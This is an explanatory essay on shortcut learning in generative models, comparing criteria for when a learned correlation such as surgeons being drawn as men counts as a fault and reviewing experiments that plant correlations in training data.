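# Shortcuts in generative models: what counts as one and how to find it

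## Shortcuts in classifiers, and how generators differ

Shortcut learning happens when a machine-learning model relies on something that merely accompanied the right answer in its training data. Researchers developed the idea for classifiers, models that take an input such as a photograph and return a label. Generative models, which produce pictures or text, learn the same correlations from the same kind of data, but it is much harder to say when one of those correlations is a fault.

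The standard example is a cow on a beach. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) put three photographs of cows through a commercial image tagger. For a cow on an Alpine pasture, the tagger returned "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its five most confident labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore", but not "cow". For the third photograph, also taken by the water, it returned "mammal" but not "cow".

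Beery and colleagues offered the three photographs only as an illustration. Their measurements come from camera traps, fixed cameras that take a picture when something warm or moving passes. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten sites in the American Southwest, then tested it on new pictures from those sites and on pictures from nine other sites in the same region. It mislabelled 19% of the animal pictures at the familiar sites and 41% at the new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal cut the errors to 8% and 20%, so the error rate still more than doubled at new sites. The mix of species was similar in both sets, so it probably does not explain the gap. The surroundings seem the most likely cause, and they could still affect the cropped pictures, because even a tight crop keeps a site's lighting and a little of its background.

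Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. They use the cow as an example. The rule "grass means cow" works as long as the test photographs come from the same places as the training photographs.

It helps to distinguish shortcuts from spurious correlations, although people often use the terms interchangeably. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo et al., 2024) defines a spurious correlation as a link in the data between the target and an attribute that is irrelevant to the intended task. A model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on that correlation. A dataset can therefore be full of cows on grass without every model trained on it using the grass to identify cows. Which attributes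 are irrelevant depends on the task. If the task is to sort bird photographs by habitat, the model should use the background rather than the shape of the beak.

Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, use a narrower definition, in which the accompanying attribute must occur with more than one label, as grass does with cows and sheep. Steinmann and colleagues object that even a perfect correlation can be spurious. This seems right, because a model would be more likely to use the grass if every cow in the training set stood on it.

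The classifier case is easy to judge because each picture has a correct label and testers can build a test set in which the correlation no longer holds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues did this with a dataset called Waterbirds in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In training, 95% of the waterbirds appeared over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appeared equally often on both backgrounds.

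A standard network averaged 97.3% accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background, weighted by their share of the training data, but reached only 60.0% on the worst one. It had made almost no mistakes on the training pictures for any combination, so it had in effect memorised the exceptions. Examples that follow the correlation are called bias-aligned, and those that go against it are called bias-conflicting. The drop in accuracy on bias-conflicting pictures measures how much harm the shortcut does. The correct labels for these pictures are clear, since a gull in front of a bamboo forest is still a waterbird.

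The accompanying attribute can be one that no person would notice. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) assigned each class in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, one of 22 JPEG compression settings, and varied how often the pictures in a class received it. When the link between class and setting was strong, accuracy fell on ordinary test pictures but rose on test pictures with the same link. Testing only on pictures with that link would therefore have made the shortcut look like an improvement.

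The method also works for models that give written answers to questions about pictures, provided the questions have right answers. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, collected 124 such shortcuts. In one, a person holding an umbrella leads a model to report rain under a visibly sunny sky. To check each suspected shortcut, they generated pictures with and without the misleading attribute, and kept the cases where accuracy differed by at least 30 percentage points for at least one model. Fifteen models, all since superseded, scored between 15% and 38% on the original questions, where guessing would give about 41%. The scores are low partly because the questions came from a pool that GPT-4o, one of the fifteen, had already got wrong.

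### What a conditional generator learns

A classifier learns p(label | input), the probability of each label given the picture. A conditional generator learns p(output | prompt), the probability of each possible output given the request. For the prompt "a cow", it samples one picture from all those the caption might accompany, and on a second request it samples another. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the aim as sampling from the data's conditional distribution.

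Training pushes generators towards that. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers fit a generator by minimising a measure of the distance between its distribution and that of the data, and judge it largely by how well its samples match the data. Suppose nine in ten training pictures with the caption "cow" show grass. Given that caption, a perfectly trained generator shows grass nine times in ten. It should also still produce cows without grass, because the most common distance measure becomes infinite if a model gives zero probability to something that occurs in the data. Real models fall short of this ideal, and are likely to do so on rare combinations, since *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* notes that conditional generation works best when each condition has many examples.

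A classifier's objective requires only enough information to choose a label. Once the grass predicts the label in most cases, the remaining error is small, and training does little to make the classifier learn what a cow looks like. A generator has to draw the cow, so its objective puts more pressure on it to learn the cow's appearance. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested whether this makes a practical difference by using generators as classifiers. They trained a generator to produce examples of each label, then assigned each new picture the label that made it most probable.

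On Waterbirds, this method scored 79.4% on the worst group, against 32.2% for an ordinary classifier. The second figure is well below the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues reported, probably because they started from a pretrained network, while Li and colleagues trained everything from scratch. The generative method did best under shifted conditions on all five benchmarks in the study. But ordinary classifiers did better on unshifted data on two of them, and in a simplified simulation the advantage reversed once the attribute that defined the label became noisy.

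Generators can still have trouble with shortcuts. These models classify birds better because they have learned what the birds look like as well as the water around them, so a model asked to draw a waterbird will probably draw water too.

### Diffusion models and language models

Most of the image generators in this field are diffusion models. In training, the developer adds random noise to a picture and the network learns to estimate the clean version. To generate a picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps. Lai and colleagues describe this process as coarse to fine, with the broad layout of a scene taking shape before its details. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so an auditor can generate thousands of outputs from a single prompt and count them.

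A separate text encoder turns the prompt into a set of numbers called a text embedding. *Not all tokens contribute equally to diffusion learning* (2026) describes how the network usually receives this embedding together with the noisy picture and relates the two through a mechanism called attention. The prompt therefore influences every denoising step.

The guidance scale, which the user or developer sets, controls how strongly an image generator steers toward the prompt. Ho and Salimans introduced the common version of guidance in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). They trained a model to denoise both with a condition, such as a prompt, and without one. At each step, the sampler compares the two estimates and moves further in the direction the prompt shifted the result. A high setting gives images that match the prompt more closely but vary less. *Guiding a Diffusion Model with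 a Bad Version of Itself* (2024) describes this as trading variety for "more canonical" images. For a prompt asking for a cow, that presumably means more images of cows in pastures.

Guidance can also make a generator's outputs differ from its training data. Lai and colleagues show that in an older form of guidance, which used a separate classifier, one value of the guidance scale corresponds to the conditional distribution itself and higher values reweight it. So when a generator's pictures look more uniform than its training data, the cause may be the sampling rather than what the network learned.

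Language models are usually autoregressive, which means they work through text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the tokens so far. To generate text, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The prompt is the beginning of the sequence. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, and training raises this probability for the texts in the training data.

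A researcher studying associations in a language model can read the probabilities of "his" and "her" after "The surgeon put on" directly, without generating any text. With a diffusion model, as Li and colleagues point out, a single pass through the network does not give the exact probability of a picture, so researchers have to approximate it or generate many pictures and count. Language models have a different complication, because each chosen token becomes part of the context for the rest. If the model writes "his", the surgeon will probably remain a man for the rest of the story.

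### Looking inside a model

Both kinds of generator are neural networks, which process their input in layers, each passing a long list of numbers to the next. The numbers produced for a given input are the model's internal activity, also called activations or representations. A diffusion model produces a new set at every denoising step and a language model at every token, so a researcher has to choose which steps or tokens to examine as well as what to look for.

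A feature is a unit or direction in that activity that represents a recognisable property. A unit is a single number in the list, and a direction is a fixed combination of many numbers, such as one whose value is high whenever the picture contains grass. (The classifier literature also uses "feature" for the property of the input, here the grass itself.) These directions aren't labelled in advance, so researchers either start from a property and search for its direction, or use a tool to find candidate features and then interpret them. One such tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the activity as a few active features out of thousands.

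A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activity to find out what information it holds. Stojnić and colleagues froze image-recognition networks and trained a linear probe on each to tell how a picture had been compressed or what camera had taken it. The probes did far better than chance, which shows that the information is present but not that the networks use it. The researchers therefore added a second test, in which the compression setting of the test picture matched either pictures of the same class or pictures of other classes, and measured how much recognition changed. The two measures mostly agreed, but in an experiment on captioned photographs, a stronger tie between camera settings and subject consistently increased the interference with recognition, while the probe results were inconclusive.

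An intervention goes further by changing the activity. The researcher strengthens, weakens or removes a feature, lets the rest of the computation run, and compares the output with that of an unchanged run. If weakening a "grass" feature in an image generator replaces the pasture and leaves the cow intact, the feature plausibly causes the pasture. If the cow is distorted too, the researcher has changed more than grass. Stojnić and colleagues used a similar method as a repair. They trained an extra layer to remove compression information from the activity of finished networks, and both the probe's accuracy and the interference with recognition fell. Sensitivity to other traces, such as resizing and camera model, also changed. These extra changes are welcome in a repair but a problem in a test of cause and effect, because the experimenter can't attribute the result to one feature.

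### Why copying a correlation is not yet an error

Two things made the cow classifier easy to judge, and neither fully applies to a generator. The tagger was wrong about the beach photograph because it missed the correct label. The prompt "a cow" has no single correct picture, since a cow on grass and a cow on a beach are both good responses.

The broken-correlation test set has only a partial counterpart for generators. An auditor can ask for "a cow on a beach" and check whether the beach appears, because the prompt specifies the background. This check doesn't cover prompts that leave the background unspecified. *SPELUNKA* (2026), which studies models that connect images and text, observes that earlier detection methods mostly look for subsets of data on which a model does badly at a defined task, and that a gap remains where there is no clear measure of performance. Open-ended generation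 is one such case.

Counting outputs also can't settle whether a generator has learned a shortcut, because whether the counts show an error depends on someone's view of what the pictures should have shown. Suppose a generator puts 90 cows out of 100 on grass. If the training pictures did the same, the generator has done what it was trained to do, and a version that showed grass half the time would be a worse model of the data. A user who wanted cows in varied places could still reasonably complain, as could one who thinks the training pictures misrepresent where cows live. A classifier that labels an empty meadow "cow", by contrast, is wrong whatever its users wanted.

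## When a learned correlation counts as a shortcut

Researchers often mean different things when they call a correlation spurious. In statistics, the word describes two things that vary together although neither causes the other. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and found only 12 that relied on a causal definition. In 126 papers, a correlation was called spurious because it fails on new data, in 104 because it is irrelevant to the task, in 80 because it does harm, and in 53 because a person doing the task would not use it. Some papers gave more than one reason. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness often reflects what a developer or user expects of the model and is rarely a property of the data.

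There are five candidate criteria for deciding whether a correlation learned by a generator is a shortcut, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Suppose, for example, that 90% of the training pictures of surgeons show men, that half of all the people in the training pictures are men, and that 70% of working surgeons are men. Two image generators, A and B, each show a man in 97% of their pictures for the prompt "a surgeon". For "a female surgeon", model A shows a woman 98% of the time and model B 60% of the time.

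### Exceeding the training data

On the first criterion, a generator is at fault when it makes a correlation stronger than it was in the training data. This is called amplification, an idea that comes from work on classifiers. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) describes it as making certain predictions for some groups more often than the training statistics would suggest. In that study's simplified image task, amplification appeared mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the class the model had to predict.

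Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, compare two proportions: the share of bias-aligned examples in the dataset and the share in the model's outputs. For the invented surgeons these are 0.90 and 0.97, so both models amplify. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, measure distance from an even split instead:

amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

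Here G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training pictures. For the surgeons, this gives |3 − 50| − |10 − 50| = 7 percentage points. A model that copies a 90% male dataset scores zero, but so does one that learns from the same dataset and generates 90% women. Seshadri and colleagues therefore leave out occupations where the majority gender differs between the training and generated pictures.

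The sample also has to be large enough. Roos and colleagues put confidence intervals around the output share by treating each picture as a trial that either follows the correlation or doesn't. If 97 of 100 pictures show men, their method gives a 95% interval of about 91% to 99%, and the lower end is just above the 90% in the data.

The main difficulty is deciding which training pictures to compare the generated ones with. Captions are more likely to mention a surgeon's gender when it is unexpected, so pictures captioned simply "surgeon" may well include a smaller share of women than surgeon pictures overall. If 97% of those plain-captioned pictures showed men, models A and B would exactly match the proportion in the relevant data. Seshadri and colleagues found that much of the apparent amplification in the image generator Stable Diffusion disappeared when they matched captions to prompts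 more closely, though some remained. The comparison is still worth making, but the training pictures need to be chosen carefully.

Sampling settings cause a similar problem. Roos and colleagues could move a single trained model's rate from below the dataset's to above it by changing only these settings. They suggest that the distribution a model has learned is the one it produces with a very large number of denoising steps. That makes sense for someone studying training, but someone auditing a product should probably use the settings its users get, and say so.

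Papers differ in what they mean by "amplification". *Generated Bias* (2024) divides the strength of an association in the generated images by its strength in the text encoder. This ratio compares two stages of one system, so it could be 1 even if the model greatly exaggerated the associations in its training data. Roos and colleagues point out that a gap between a model's outputs and real-world statistics doesn't show amplification, because the model may have copied a skewed dataset.

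A model that reproduced a biased dataset exactly would show no amplification, even on a perfect measure. Seshadri and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that merely preserving a bias may be undesirable.

### Making independent attributes dependent

Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *CoInD*, propose a criterion that a faithful copy can fail. They assume that certain attributes, such as a handwritten digit and its colour, vary independently in the world and together produce the image. The way people collect training data then introduces a dependence: perhaps most of the fours happen to be green. A model that has learned how the attributes really behave should satisfy conditional independence:

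p(C₁, …, Cₙ | X) = p(C₁ | X) × … × p(Cₙ | X)

For a picture of a female surgeon, the probability that the model assigns to "surgeon and woman" should equal the product of its probabilities for "surgeon" and "woman".

A diffusion model doesn't output these probabilities, so Gaudi and colleagues infer them from how well it removes noise. They add noise to a picture and have the model estimate that noise under each possible description. The smaller the error under a description, the higher the probability they assign to it. They then measure how far the joint probabilities are from the product of the separate ones:

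JSD = average over images of D( p(C₁, …, Cₙ | X) ‖ p(C₁ | X) × … × p(Cₙ | X) )

D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions lie from their average. It is zero only when the two are identical.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to "female surgeon" for a picture of one, and 0.95 to "woman", but only 0.4 to "surgeon" on its own, because its surgeons are nearly all men. The product is 0.38, well short of 0.9, and the gap raises the score. (In a consistent set of probabilities, "female surgeon" could never be more likely than "surgeon". These estimates come from separate runs of the model, so nothing forces them to agree.)

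Gaudi and colleagues also prove that fitting the training data perfectly doesn't help. Applied to the surgeons, their argument runs as follows. A model that has learned the data exactly produces surgeons from this mixture:

p(X | surgeon) = 0.9 × p(X | male surgeon) + 0.1 × p(X | female surgeon)

The model can learn exactly what male and female surgeons look like and still combine them with the wrong weights. If gender and occupation were independent, the weights would be the shares of men and women among people in general, here 0.5 and 0.5. Independence doesn't require equal shares. If 90% of the people in every occupation were men, a 90% male set of surgeons would show no dependence.

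One objection is that someone has to decide which attributes should be independent. *CoInD* covers only attributes that have no causal relation to each other. A companion paper, *Compositional World Knowledge Leads to High Utility Synthetic Data* (2025), acknowledges that the attributes people want to control may be causally related in practice, as age and grey hair are. It argues for independence anyway, because control requires it. Someone who wants to set hair colour and gender separately, for example, needs a model that doesn't add a beard when prompted for blond hair. That is a good reason to want independence in a particular tool, but it doesn't show that a model without it has learned something false about the world.

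The method also needs a fixed list of attributes and data labelled with them, which an auditor of a general-purpose generator usually lacks. It is unclear how high a score must be to matter, since a standard model scored 0.16 even when every combination appeared equally often in training. Some of the published scores exceed 1, the maximum for this divergence in bits, so they must be on another scale and are useful mainly for comparing models within the study.

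### Failing on an unusual request

A more direct test is to ask a model for the combination that goes against the correlation. Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in Diffusion Models and How to Fix Them*, define spuriousness in generative models by whether a model can combine attributes faithfully. In *CoInD*, they measure this with the conformity score, the share of outputs in which a classifier finds all the requested attributes. For "a female surgeon", model A scores 0.98 and model B scores 0.60.

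Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues (2025), in *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts*, describe how such failures arise. One concept contextually contradicts a second when the model associates the first with a third concept that is incompatible with the second. In their example, a prompt asks for a butterfly in a bee's hive, and the generator often draws the butterfly on a flower instead. Similarly, model B associates "surgeon" with "man", which conflicts with "female". Huberman and colleagues distinguish this from a direct contradiction, such as a girl who smiles and frowns at once. Failure on a direct contradiction doesn't count as a shortcut, because the requested image is impossible to draw.

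The attribute can also be a role. The survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) cites prompts such as "boy feeding woman", for which generators tend to draw a woman feeding a boy. An auditor who checked only that the image contained a boy and a woman would miss the mistake.

A failed request may have a cause other than a learned correlation. The model may have seen too few examples of the combination or may handle long prompts badly, or the classifier that labels the pictures may be wrong. Control prompts can rule out much of this. If model B draws a woman almost every time for "a female teacher" and a man almost every time for "a male surgeon", it responds correctly to the gender words and can draw surgeons. The content of the failed pictures also helps identify the cause. If the other 40% of pictures show male surgeons,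 "surgeon" has probably overridden "female". If they show women in office clothes, the model has left out the surgeon, which may be the same correlation working in the other direction.

This criterion is the easiest to defend because the prompt specifies what is correct, such as a cow on a beach. But model A passes comfortably, and still only three in every hundred surgeons it shows are women when the prompt leaves gender open. A model can also succeed on unusual requests without satisfying conditional independence. Models that Gaudi and colleagues trained on skewed data drew requested combinations almost perfectly, but did worse when the sampler had to build the same combinations from separately learned attributes.

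### A cause inside the model

Another approach is to look for the tie in the model's internal activity. On this criterion, there is a shortcut if the representation of one concept causes the other attribute to appear. The test is an intervention, and the size of the effect is a difference between two output rates:

effect = p(man | surgeon feature switched on) − p(man | surgeon feature switched off)

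The test switches the feature on and keeps the prompt, the starting noise and everything else the same. If this adds an operating theatre and a gown but leaves the share of men unchanged, something other than the feature must account for the men.

Much of the evidence about internal associations fails this test. Huberman and colleagues examined attention maps, which indicate which parts of a picture each word of the prompt influences. In "a howling wolf", the word "howling" was linked to the moon as well as to the wolf's mouth. In "a woman writing with a dart", "writing" was linked to the object in her hand more strongly than "dart" was, and the generator failed to replace the pen with a dart. The stronger link to "writing" plausibly explains the failure, but attention maps, like probes, don't establish causes. A proper test would be to weaken the influence of "writing" on that part of the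 picture and see whether a dart appears.

In *OASIS Uncovers*, Dehdashtian, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) measure how a stereotype grows during generation. At each step, they run the model with a description that includes the attribute and one that excludes it, and use the difference as the attribute's direction. They then check how closely the model's step follows that direction. The method shows when an attribute appears during generation, but it can't show which part of the model is responsible because it leaves the generation unchanged.

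Finding an internal cause for a behavior also doesn't show that the behavior is a fault. Everything a generator does consistently has an internal cause, including correct behavior such as drawing wheels on bicycles. Suppose 90% of the surgeons in the training pictures are men, and the model therefore draws a man for "surgeon" 90% of the time. An intervention should find that "surgeon" has a real effect on the gender of the person drawn, even though the model has reproduced its data correctly.

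The internal test is still worth doing because it can distinguish a learned correlation from other explanations. A company may rewrite users' prompts before the generator receives them, or filter out some of the pictures, and an auditor who only counts outputs could mistake the effect of either for something the model has learned. An intervention might also explain the difference between models A and B. The output figures don't show whether "surgeon" pushes towards "man" equally strongly in both models while "female" has a weaker effect in B.

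### Departing from a chosen reference

The last criterion compares outputs with a reference distribution chosen on ethical or practical grounds. Smith and colleagues find three kinds of target in the literature. Demographic parity means equal shares for each group, and proportional representation means matching outside figures such as employment statistics. Performance parity means the generator follows prompts and draws people equally well for every group. Model B fails on performance parity if it draws male surgeons more reliably than female ones, regardless of how many women it draws by default.

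Dehdashtian and colleagues argue that a departure from equal shares shows a bias but not necessarily a stereotype. Their stereotype score counts only an excess over the real-world share, and only in the direction of the stereotype:

score = max(0, share in outputs − share in the real world)

An auditor then chooses a threshold above which the score counts. Models A and B score 0.97 − 0.70 = 0.27. A generator that drew mostly female doctors would score zero for the stereotype that doctors are male, even though its doctors would be far from evenly split between men and women. This fits the ordinary meaning of "stereotype", but the auditor must also choose which real-world figure to use, since the share of men among surgeons varies by country and year.

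The choice of reference can decide the result. *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) measures error as the sum of the squared differences between the observed and target shares. For the surgeons, the error is 0.44 against equal shares, 0.15 against the invented workforce and 0.01 against the training data. Someone who chose the reference after seeing the pictures could make either model's error look very large or close to zero.

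*FairGen* (2025) presents a method for steering a generator towards any distribution its user specifies. It treats the question of who should choose that distribution as out of scope because the answer may depend on the use. Nizam and Davis let users choose the target, record it before generating anything, and then check the pictures against it. They don't claim that this prevents biased targets, but it lets a reader dispute the target separately from the measurement. That seems the best available answer to the charge that the criterion is arbitrary.

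Their study also shows that the reference and the measurement need to use the same categories. Employment statistics report race and ethnicity, but Nizam and Davis measured skin tone because they don't think race can be reliably judged from a picture. So they could calculate the error only for targets expressed in skin tones, and had to limit themselves to reporting which way the pictures had shifted for the others.

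A target also needs a tolerance. Smith and colleagues distinguish target fairness, which measures distance from an ideal, from threshold fairness, which also specifies how much distance is acceptable. They find that most studies set a target but no threshold. The two aren't always easy to distinguish. They cite one study as an example of both because it checked whether occupations fell within five percentage points of US workforce figures.

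| Criterion | Comparison | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds the training data | 97% men against 90% | Fails | Fails |
| Makes independent attributes dependent | 97% men among surgeons against 50% among people in the training data | Fails, if gender and occupation should be independent | Fails, on the same condition |
| Fails on an unusual request | Women in pictures of "a female surgeon" | Passes, at 98% | Fails, at 60% |
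| Has a cause inside the model | Outputs with the surgeon feature on and off | Unknown without an intervention | Unknown without an intervention |
| Departs from a chosen reference | 97% men against 50% or 70% | Fails on both | Fails on both |

An auditor who used only the prompt "a surgeon" could not tell these models apart. The independence row is also indirect, since the output shares suggest a dependence but don't give its divergence score. A third model that showed men in exactly 90% of its pictures would pass the amplification test but still fail on independence and both outside references.

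### Strawberries, polar bears, painters and wheelchairs

The surgeon example is fairly easy to classify because few people think being a man is part of being a surgeon. Other correlated features are harder to classify.

Most strawberries in photographs are red, and a generator that always draws them red may well be amplifying that correlation, since a few training pictures will show unripe or white ones. Hardly anyone would call this a fault, because people expect red when they ask for a strawberry, and making colour independent of fruit would produce blue ones. But if someone asks for an unripe green strawberry and gets a red one, the generator has made a mistake, for the same reason as model B.

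Polar bears on snow are a similar case, which Huberman and colleagues give as an example of an association that goes beyond the prompt and is often helpful. Steinmann and colleagues would call the correlation world-induced, because it exists outside the dataset, rather than sampling-induced, which would mean that the way people collected the data created it. Applied to animals and backgrounds, the independence criterion would require images generated for "a polar bear" to show a kitchen or a desert as often as pictures in general do. Independence is a strange default here, but it is a reasonable requirement when someone asks for a polar bear in a zoo and needs the generator to leave out the snow. The criterion therefore seems better suited to judging what a model can do on request than what it should do by default.

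An attribute that a model has learned to associate with a painter's name may be exactly what the user wants. Someone who asks for a motorway in the style of Monet wants Monet's brushwork, and a generator that separated the brushwork from the name would have failed to learn what the name means. A generator might also add water lilies because Monet painted them so often, but that would be a mistake, since the prompt asks for his style and not his subjects. The brushwork can be a mistake too, if the prompt is "a photograph of Monet's garden". The attributes that belong to a concept therefore can't be fixed once for each word, because they depend on how the word is used in the prompt.

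Disability and wheelchairs are the hardest of these cases. Some disabled people use wheelchairs and most don't, so the correlation is real, but a wheelchair isn't part of the concept. Suppose a generator shows one in nearly every picture of "a disabled person". It may not be amplifying a correlation in its training data, because people probably don't often caption a photograph "disabled" when the disability is invisible. It may also handle unusual requests correctly, leaving the wheelchair out of "a deaf woman reading". An intervention might find a strong link between the two concepts, but it would also find one between strawberries and red. The complaint is that the pictures misrepresent who disabled people are, and only a comparison with an outside reference can detect that.

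Some correlations are accidents of the dataset. Steinmann and colleagues imagine one in which the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature and the landbird pictures don't. A generator trained on it might add a signature to every waterbird picture. This would not count as a shortcut under the amplification criterion, but it is hard to think of a user who would want the signature.

### A working definition

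These cases suggest measuring three things separately. A default association is the attribute a model supplies when the prompt leaves it open. The auditor measures it by counting outputs for a plain prompt and comparing the result with that of a more general prompt under the same settings. If "a person" also produced 97% men, the association would not be specific to surgeons. Amplification is how much the attribute's share of the outputs exceeds its share of the matching training data. Binding is an association that persists when the prompt explicitly asks for something else. The auditor measures it by counting how often the unwanted attribute still appears, using control prompts to rule out other failures. If all the failures show men, binding is 2% in model A and 40% in model B.

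A shortcut in a generator is a learned tie between a requested concept and an attribute that merely accompanied it in training. It makes the output wrong where the tie should not hold. When the tie is binding, the auditor can see that an output is wrong by comparing it with the prompt. If it is only a default association, no single picture is wrong, so the auditor has to compare the whole set with a reference distribution. Amplification, where the association is stronger in the outputs than in the training data, is a fault only if the auditor has chosen the training data as the standard. If amplification were always a fault, a generator trained on pictures in which 97% of strawberries were red would count as faulty for making all of them red.

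Before generating any pictures, the auditor should state the reference, the tolerance, the prompts, the sampling settings and the categories used for labelling. For amplification, this includes stating which captions count as matching. An audit of the model's internal features can then test whether the model has learned the correlation, or whether the pattern comes from the sampler or from something the company has added around the model.

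Applying the definition takes judgement. The auditor has to decide whether an attribute belongs to a concept or merely accompanied it, and people will disagree about cases like the wheelchair. They may also disagree about whether a generator should show the world as it is, as its training pictures show it, or in equal shares. The tolerance also depends on the use. Model A's 2% failure rate hardly matters to someone who can discard a picture and try again, but may matter a good deal to a publisher that illustrates thousands of pages automatically.

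## Experiments that plant a correlation in the training data

People who audit a released image generator usually can't see its training pictures, and even when they can, they can't easily tell whether a correlation caused a particular failure. Researchers avoid much of this difficulty by building the dataset themselves. They choose which attributes go together and how often, train a model on that data, and can train a second model on data without the correlation for comparison. They know what the model saw and what it should have learned, so they can check its output against that.

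*ELROND* (2026), for example, uses 100,000 synthetic pictures of single shapes to test a method for finding variation inside diffusion models. The experimenters chose which attributes would vary for each shape, so they knew how many kinds of variation the method should find. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) applies the same approach to text. It trains only on positive restaurant reviews that mention ambiance and negative ones that don't, which ties ambiance to praise, and uses 4,279 counter-examples as the test set.

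### A missing combination

The simplest way to plant a correlation is to leave one combination of attributes out of the training set. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small diffusion models on pictures of circles that were red or blue and large or small. The training set had 2,048 pictures each of large red, large blue and small red circles but no small blue ones, so every small circle was red. They then asked the models for a small blue circle. The request gave the colour and size as a short list of numbers, so ambiguous wording could not explain a failure. A separate classifier, which had made no mistakes on test pictures, judged the output.

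Early in training, the models produced something close to one of the combinations they had seen. Which one depended on what Park and colleagues call the concept signal, a measure of how much the picture changes when one attribute changes:

σᵢ = |∂G(z) / ∂zᵢ|

Here z is the list of attributes, zᵢ is one of them, and G is the process that turns the list into a picture. The researchers strengthened the colour signal by making red and blue more distinct, and the size signal by making the large and small circles differ more. Models learned an attribute sooner when its signal was stronger. Models asked for a small blue circle at first drew small red ones if size had the stronger signal, and large blue ones if colour did.

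With more training, the outputs turned sharply towards the missing combination. *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (2024) reproduced this detour in simpler networks, derived a mathematical explanation, and confirmed in text-conditioned diffusion models that accuracy on unseen combinations doesn't improve steadily. So a model that draws a small red circle when asked for the missing combination may just need more training, and may not have learned a lasting shortcut.

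### What the model can draw and what a prompt gets from it

Park and colleagues then tested whether a model was able to draw small blue circles before it started drawing them on request. They saved copies of the model throughout training and tried three ways of getting each copy to draw one.

One was the ordinary request. Another was an intervention on the model's internal activity. The network first converts the request into an internal list of numbers, h, and the researchers changed it as follows:

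h′ = h + α·h(blue) − β·h(large)

This adds some of the direction for "blue" and removes some of the direction for "large", with α and β setting the amounts. In the third method, which they call overprompting, they left the network unchanged and exaggerated the request. If the training data's blue was a muted shade with red, green and blue values of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, they asked for colours as extreme as 0.05, 0.05 and 0.95.

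The test covered five separately trained models. With the ordinary request, some reached nearly 100% accuracy after about 8,000 training steps and others never did. Both other methods worked in all five models from about 6,000 steps, which was also when the outputs turned sharply.

The comparison slightly favours the special methods, because the researchers tried several strengths and, at least for overprompting, reported the best result. But no method worked before the turn, and stronger guidance didn't either, so trying more settings can't fully explain their advantage. The model seems to learn to vary colour and size separately before it learns to connect the ordinary request to that ability. The researchers also took the part of the finished network that processes the request and put it into earlier copies. This produced the missing picture early in some runs but not others, so the problem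 is only sometimes confined to that part.

This matters for binding, where a correlation persists despite the prompt. If a user asks for a small blue circle and gets a red one, the picture is wrong whatever the cause. But if an intervention produces the blue circle, the model can already draw it, and a developer may be able to fix the problem without new training pictures. Counting outputs alone wouldn't show that the model has this ability.

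The result also held for photographs, though performance was weaker. Park and colleagues used CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits with labelled attributes, and left out women wearing hats. After two million training steps, the model still mostly produced women without hats when asked for a woman with a hat, but interventions produced the hats from about step 500,000. When the team left out smiling women instead, the outputs turned similarly towards the missing combination but had not fully reached it by the end of training.

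### Hiding a word in the captions

The next experiment changed only the descriptions of the pictures. Park and colleagues trained models on red circles, blue circles and red triangles, and tested them on blue triangles. They hid the word "red" in the descriptions of a chosen share of the red triangles, leaving only the shape. The test request always named both the colour and the shape.

When no words were hidden, the model drew a blue triangle correctly. As more descriptions lacked the colour, the triangles turned purple and finally red, and learning slowed. When half the descriptions lacked the colour, ordinary requests still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 steps, while exaggerated requests reached 100% accuracy after about 1,000.

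The researchers describe the shift with a simple model of training, in which the outputs move towards the lowest point of this function:

L(z₁, z₂) = ((1 − sα) − z₁)² + (1 − z₂)²

Here z₁ is colour, from 0 for red to 1 for blue, and z₂ is shape, with 1 for a triangle. This α is the percentage of descriptions with the colour hidden, and s, which they set to 0.01, is how much each percentage point matters. With no colours hidden, the function's lowest point is at (1, 1), a blue triangle. It moves to (0.5, 1), a purple triangle, at 50% and to (0, 1), a red triangle, at 100%. The function matches the observed drift well, but it assumes the steady shift from blue to red rather than explaining it.

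A likely explanation is that when a picture of a red triangle is captioned only "triangle", that word is the only thing the model can link to the red. The same thing probably happens with real captions, because people leave out what they consider obvious. Park and colleagues give the example of strawberries, which few captions describe as red. When they asked a leading image generator of the time for a yellow strawberry, it drew a red one.

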